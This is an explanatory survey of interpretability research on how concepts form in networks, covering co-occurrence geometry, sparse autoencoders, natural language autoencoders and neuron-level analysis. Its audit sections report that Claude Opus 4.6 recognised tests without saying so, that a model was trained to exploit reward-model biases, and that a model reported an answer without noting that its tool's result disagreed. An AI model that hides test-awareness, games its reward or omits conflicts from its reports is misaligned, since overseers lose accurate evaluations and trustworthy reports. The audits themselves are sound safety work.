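The eigenvector (1,1,1,1) gives every season the same coordinate. The next two, (1,0,−1,0) and (0,1,0,−1), both have a stretching factor of 2, and the last has a factor of 0. After scaling, the middle two place spring at (1,0), summer at (0,1), autumn at (−1,0) and winter at (0,−1). These points lie on a circle in calendar order, although the only assumption was that the counts depend on how far apart two seasons are.

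The same argument applies to the twelve months, and Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. For historical years, which do not repeat, the theory predicts an open curve from which a linear probe can recover the date. A timeline that a probe finds in a model may therefore result from which years people mention together.

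After the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia counts, the resulting word vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" shows the reverse pattern. A handful of such seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

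*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives a similar explanation for yes-or-no attributes. If attributes such as gender and royalty determine which words occur together, the difference between the embeddings of "queen" and "king" is roughly the same as the difference between those of "woman" and "man". This pattern also holds when the pairs themselves are missing from the text.

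*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extended the approach to categories within categories. Nava and Wyart assumed that words closer together in a hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", appear together more often than words further apart, such as "tree" and "organism". Under this assumption, the theory predicts that the leading directions separate broad groups first, such as plants from animals, and finer ones later, such as birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec and in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

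Park, Choe and colleagues found that in language models, the direction that distinguishes birds from other animals is nearly at right angles to the direction for animals in general. This would be useful because a model could change a bird into a fish without making it less of an animal. But Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles from co-occurrence alone, so the angles are not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchical concepts. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) generalises the theory to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to reproduce the spherical arrangement of celestial objects that earlier work had found in language models.

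These derivations all apply to fixed word vectors, but in a language model, a word's activation also depends on the sentence. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months' activations became more circular from layer to layer, which Karkada and colleagues leave unexplained. The theory also explains little so far about concepts that depend on a whole passage, such as grief in a story that never mentions it.

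### Tracing a concept to training examples

Counting words works for concepts that are named in the text. For images, Konz and colleagues used TRAK, which uses gradients to estimate how much each training example influenced an output. They applied it to probes for two concepts, snakes and abrupt changes from fine detail to smooth surface, in image classifiers trained on a tenth of ImageNet. The training images that most influenced the snake probes showed whole snakes for deeper layers and snake-like textures for an early layer.

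Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential pictures, retrained the classifiers, and fitted new probes. For both concepts, the new probes were as accurate as the originals. The researchers conclude that what a network learns about a concept comes from many examples rather than a few.

That is plausible, but the test was lenient. The probes' own training pictures stayed the same, so the probes could still learn what a snake looks like if the network supplied suitable features. Pictures of lizards or fish might have been enough for the network to learn those features. The influence scores were also similar for most pictures, so the top 10,000 may not have been much more important than the rest. For the change in detail, the test set had only 20 pictures, so accuracy could only change in steps of 5 percentage points. Removing every picture of a snake would have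 been a harder test.

Attribution in image generators has the added problem that one picture combines several concepts. If a model draws Pikachu in pencil, ordinary attribution tends to find other pencil drawings. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, isolate the character by comparing the model's noise predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". Each training picture $i$ then receives the score

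$$I_i = g_c^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient, with respect to the model's weights, of a loss that strengthens the concept, and $g_i$ is the gradient of a loss that pulls the output toward picture $i$. The matrix $H$ corrects for the curvature of the training loss. A high score means strengthening the concept and pulling the output toward the picture would change the weights in similar ways.

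To test the method, the researchers trained a generator on blue triangles and on red and blue circles, then had it draw red triangles. On average, 90% of the ten training pictures with the highest colour scores were red, and 80% of the ten with the highest shape scores were triangles. The two best methods for whole pictures always found triangles but never anything red. The researchers also trained a generator on photographs of faces that included no smiling men with glasses, then had it generate them. Their method found pictures with the right attribute 97% of the time, compared with 67% for the best alternative.

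A picture counts as correct in these tests if it contains the concept, so a program that merely searched for red pictures would get a perfect score for colour. The tests don't show that the generator would have learned red less well without those pictures.

In another test, the researchers knew the correct answers because they had taught Stable Diffusion a new word from a few example pictures. They then searched for those examples among 100,000 other pictures. Across a sample of 48 cases, the method retrieved 95.5% of the examples within its top ten results, compared with 4% for ordinary TRAK. But this training changed only the vector for the new word and left the network's weights the same, so the test provides little evidence about how the network originally learned its concepts.

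### Separating the data from the architecture and the probe

A probe's ability to read a concept from a network may depend partly on the training data, the network's architecture or the probe itself. To separate these influences, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed. Control tasks help measure the probe's contribution and untrained networks help measure the architecture's, but neither identifies which training data contributed to the concept.

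An and colleagues repeated their grammar experiment on a T5 model that had not been pretrained on ordinary text. The model still learned the first artificial language, with more than 98% of its translations correct. But this raised its score on the second language only from 4.7% to 6.7%, while the pretrained model had gained more than 50 percentage points. The larger gain therefore depended on pretraining as well as on the architecture and the first language. The experiment does not show which properties of ordinary text were responsible.

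Park, Okawa and colleagues trained generators on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and deleted the word "red" from some of the triangle captions. With complete captions, the prompt "blue triangle" produced a blue triangle. As they deleted the word more often, the triangle turned purple and finally red, because the captions no longer distinguished being a triangle from being red. The architecture and the test stayed the same, so the captions must have caused the difference. This is strong evidence about the source of a concept, although it comes from the pictures a very small model produced, not from its activations.

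A network must learn the order of the months from text, because nothing in it marks "March" as closer to "April" than to "August" before training. The architecture could still favour a circle over some other shape. Comparing different architectures trained on similar data helps test this. Word2vec, which has no attention layers, produces the same circle as a large language model.

The origin of emotion concepts is harder to test. If language models acquire these concepts from human writing, a grief probe should do worse on a model trained without any grieving characters than on one whose training text had lost an equal amount of other fiction. Both probes would have to use the same labelled stories. Equal scores would be hard to interpret, though, because other text could have supplied the concept, as seasonal words did for the months, or the probe might be able to detect grief from the stories'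 vocabulary alone.

Researchers could learn more by predicting how a particular change to the training text would alter a concept. For example, they could rewrite the text so that grieving characters laugh and tell jokes, then train the same architecture on the original and rewritten versions. If the concept of grief comes from the text, its direction should be closer to the direction for amusement in the model trained on the rewritten version. The architecture and the probe's examples would be the same for both models, so neither could explain the difference.

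## Methods that find concepts without labels

A probe can find only concepts that someone thought to label. Linear probes did poorly on the Othello board until researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", and for most concepts nobody knows which relabelling to try. Other methods therefore look for structure in the activations without using labels. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, describe this as a shift from testing whether a model encodes a known concept to finding out which concepts it encodes.

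The second question is harder because there is no list of correct answers to compare with. A discovery method returns patterns, and someone still has to work out what each one represents.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The reasoning is that a model may represent many thousands of concepts, but only a few of them matter for any one input. If $x$ is the activation, the network computes

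$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d h + b_d$$

Each entry of $h$ is called a feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_d$, which it adds to the rebuilt activation $\hat x$ in proportion to its value. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second term, the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, penalises the use of many features.

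Suppose the activation is (3,4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). It could rebuild the activation exactly from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, with a penalty of $7\lambda$. It could also rebuild it exactly from 5 units of the third feature, with a penalty of only $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours features that match directions in which activations often point.

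The penalty also makes feature values too small. With $\lambda = 1$, using 4.5 units of the third feature instead of 5 lowers the total loss from 5 to 4.75, even though the copy is worse. Singh and colleagues used a common alternative that drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest features for each activation.

Sparsity does not guarantee that a feature matches one concept. If rain and sadness always occurred together in a model's training text and had perpendicular directions, the sparsity penalty would be $2\lambda$ for two separate features with values of 1, but only $1.41\lambda$ for a single "rain and sadness" feature. Discovery methods can therefore merge concepts that occur together, just as a probe can.

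### Features of music

Wei and colleagues had probed the music generator MusicGen for seven music theory concepts they chose beforehand. Singh and colleagues instead ran about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long, through a large and a small version of MusicGen. They trained autoencoders on five layers of each version, with four settings per layer.

The widest autoencoders had 65,536 features. If only 1% of those were active, listening to ten clips of each would take more than 18 hours, so the researchers filtered and named features automatically. They discarded any feature that was active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the tracks in a validation set. This left 4,697 features, of which 4,527 came from the large model. The number of distinct concepts is smaller, because different autoencoders often found the same one. For example, three found distorted rock at the same layer.

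To name a feature in a language model, researchers usually look at the words that activate it most strongly. A token in MusicGen lasts about 20 milliseconds, too short to recognise anything, so Singh and colleagues averaged each feature over whole tracks and took the ten tracks with the highest values. They gave these tracks to Gemini, which accepts audio, and asked it to propose a name and description for the feature. They also ran the tracks through audio classifiers that assign tags from fixed lists.

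Some features matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others had no established name. One responded to electronic beeps and glitches, another to a single sustained note on any instrument, and a third to wavering bell-like sounds. A fourth responded to piano in romantic pop ballads, apparently because of the rigid timing and even loudness of computer-sequenced playing. A probing study would have missed these unless someone had thought to collect examples.

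The evidence that the names are right is limited. The researchers labelled these examples by hand, and a feature's ten top tracks are little evidence of what it responds to more weakly. In a larger test, 80 listeners chose the best of several candidate names for each feature and rated their confidence, which averaged 3.96 out of 5 for names from the classifiers and 3.19 for names from Gemini. But a classifier with a fixed list of tags can't name features that have no established name, and those are the features that make discovery worthwhile.

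Singh and colleagues also steered the large model with 1,071 of the features while it generated a "simple melody". Only about a quarter of these features brought the music closer to the feature's top tracks. Ten listeners then tried to match steered music to its target. They chose correctly 66 times out of 100, compared with 33 expected from guessing. The clips came from the 50 features that had steered best, so the test shows that some features affect the music, but not that most do.

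Names for features in language models have similar problems. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* recounts a 2023 project that had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL from the texts that activated them most. A language model then used each description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of new text, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Only about 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A low score could mean that the description was poor, that the neuron had no short description, or that the language model predicted activations badly.

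A sensible name for a feature is also only weak evidence that the network learned the concept in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text, which removes the separate step of naming. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $z$ is the description and $R(z)$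 the rebuilt activation, both copies train to reduce

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients cannot pass back through a choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to a smaller error more likely.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the verbaliser produced garbled text, but the reconstructor could still recover the activation from it. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation, and added a penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable.

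They measured success by the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction explained. With the summaries alone, this share was between 30% and 40%, and further training raised it to between 60% and 80%.

The researchers used five tests with known answers to find out whether better reconstruction made the descriptions more informative. One test checked whether a description mentioned a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models tested, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, the score on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%. They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French before reconstruction. These changes reduced the explained variation only a little, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

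### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it.

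This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. A probe for "the user's first language is Russian" might have detected the same thing, but nobody had a reason to build one.

The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random positions in each reply and counted a transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never said it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

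Two interventions supported this reading. Steering the model toward "being tested" raised the rate on all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

These results don't fully separate recognising a test from recognising the format of one, a problem that also affected probes for evaluation awareness. One excerpt counted as awareness only described the text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench. Making prompts more realistic also changes their format, so either explanation could account for the drop after rewriting. The method can also miss awareness. On a blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than were identified from the model's own written statements, and even descriptions taken right beside those statements did not mention a test.

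### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Readers can catch such an error by checking the prompt, but a false claim about what the model believes would be much harder to catch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text to learn when the descriptions are reliable. General themes were right more often than specific details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved. Reconstruction can improve without the claims becoming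 more accurate because naming the wrong Korean chronicle can still help the reconstructor produce an activation for Korean history.

The verbaliser may also add information that isn't in the activation. In one test, an auditing agent had to discover why a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in every recipe. The model had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its replies. Without access to the training data, agents given the verbaliser's descriptions found this cause in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned the same biases, and its descriptions may have come from that training rather than from the activation. The descriptions are still useful to an auditor who wants a lead, but the result is weaker evidence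 about what the activation contained.

Editing a description is a more direct test. For the carrot prompt, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was preparing to use "rabbit" as its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout a description, then converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, it stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some replies were odd.

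### Neurons or directions

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes look for directions in activation space. A simpler approach would be to study individual neurons, the units inside a feed-forward layer. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Many researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

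The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that spans several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this when each concept is rarely present. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

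$$(1,\,0), \qquad (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

If only the first concept is present, the scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative scores with zero gives the right answer. If the first two are present together, each scores only 0.5. But if each concept independently occurs in 1% of inputs, a given pair appears together in only 1 in 10,000, so the interference causes little error overall. The first neuron helps represent all three concepts, so studying it alone would be confusing.

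In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the research company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find some of that evidence, a circuit that seemed to spread information about cars into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Re-examination found no later neuron that read that combination. The classifier's last layer had also seemed almost impossible to interpret, but 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a model with the same size and training data and a later, improved architecture.

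Cammarata splits each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B into two halves, its positive and its negative activations, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Jobs that look unrelated may have developed from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job. Someone who saw the neuron only after training could reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two.

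*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, reports more measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in the model's expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to distinguish from passages about a specific topic such as Colorado. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

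A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A complete explanation of one prediction could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had one clear meaning. The result doesn't show that any neuron has several meanings.

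*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

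This result covers only the concepts a neuron contributes to "at once". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes neurons as contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context, so a neuron could still serve different concepts in different texts. Shone and Dunlap also identified each contribution with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that finds concepts a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens could miss a contribution that no word describes. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable neuron may hold only a small part of the model's information about something.

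Directions can also be hard to interpret, because one direction may not stand for one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. If its direction stood for one concept, adding more of the vector should only have strengthened that concept. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the experiment shows that such vectors exist, but not that a model's own concepts work this way. The experiment also tested only steering, so a linear probe may still detect a concept accurately.

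Both sides could be partly right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Model sizes make this plausible. Llama-3-8B has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), which all write to a residual stream with only 4,096 entries. Even if every neuron had a single meaning, at most 4,096 of the vectors they write could be at right angles to one another. Most probes read the residual stream, where concepts would still overlap, so researchers would need directions there even if Goodfire is right about neurons.

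### Using labelled probes and discovery together

When researchers know which concept they want and can collect good examples, a labelled probe is usually the better tool. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, probes separated known concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, except at very high correlations. Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons selected without training a classifier generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

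Probes also need far less compute. To read an activation, a linear probe needs one multiplication per entry, while a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, which rules out routine monitoring.

Discovery is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the replies in Russian. Researchers can then use labelled examples to test what it finds. To check the feature for pop-ballad piano, a researcher could synthesise the same ballads with rigid and with human timing, on piano and on guitar. If the feature responded to rigid timing on both instruments, its name would be wrong, and a probe trained on the new examples could measure timing directly.

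Discovery methods can also expose faults in a probe. If a sadness probe gives false positives, a sparse autoencoder might show that a feature for rain or hospitals is active in most of them. The researcher could then add cheerful stories set in hospitals to the probe's training data.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. During the Opus 4.6 audit, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced the reply through sparse features and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was already active while the model read the question. The agreement is convincing because the tracing did not depend on the verbaliser's text. The steering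 experiment on evaluation awareness is less independent, because its vector came from prompts that announced a test and so could encode their wording or format as well as the belief that a test is under way.
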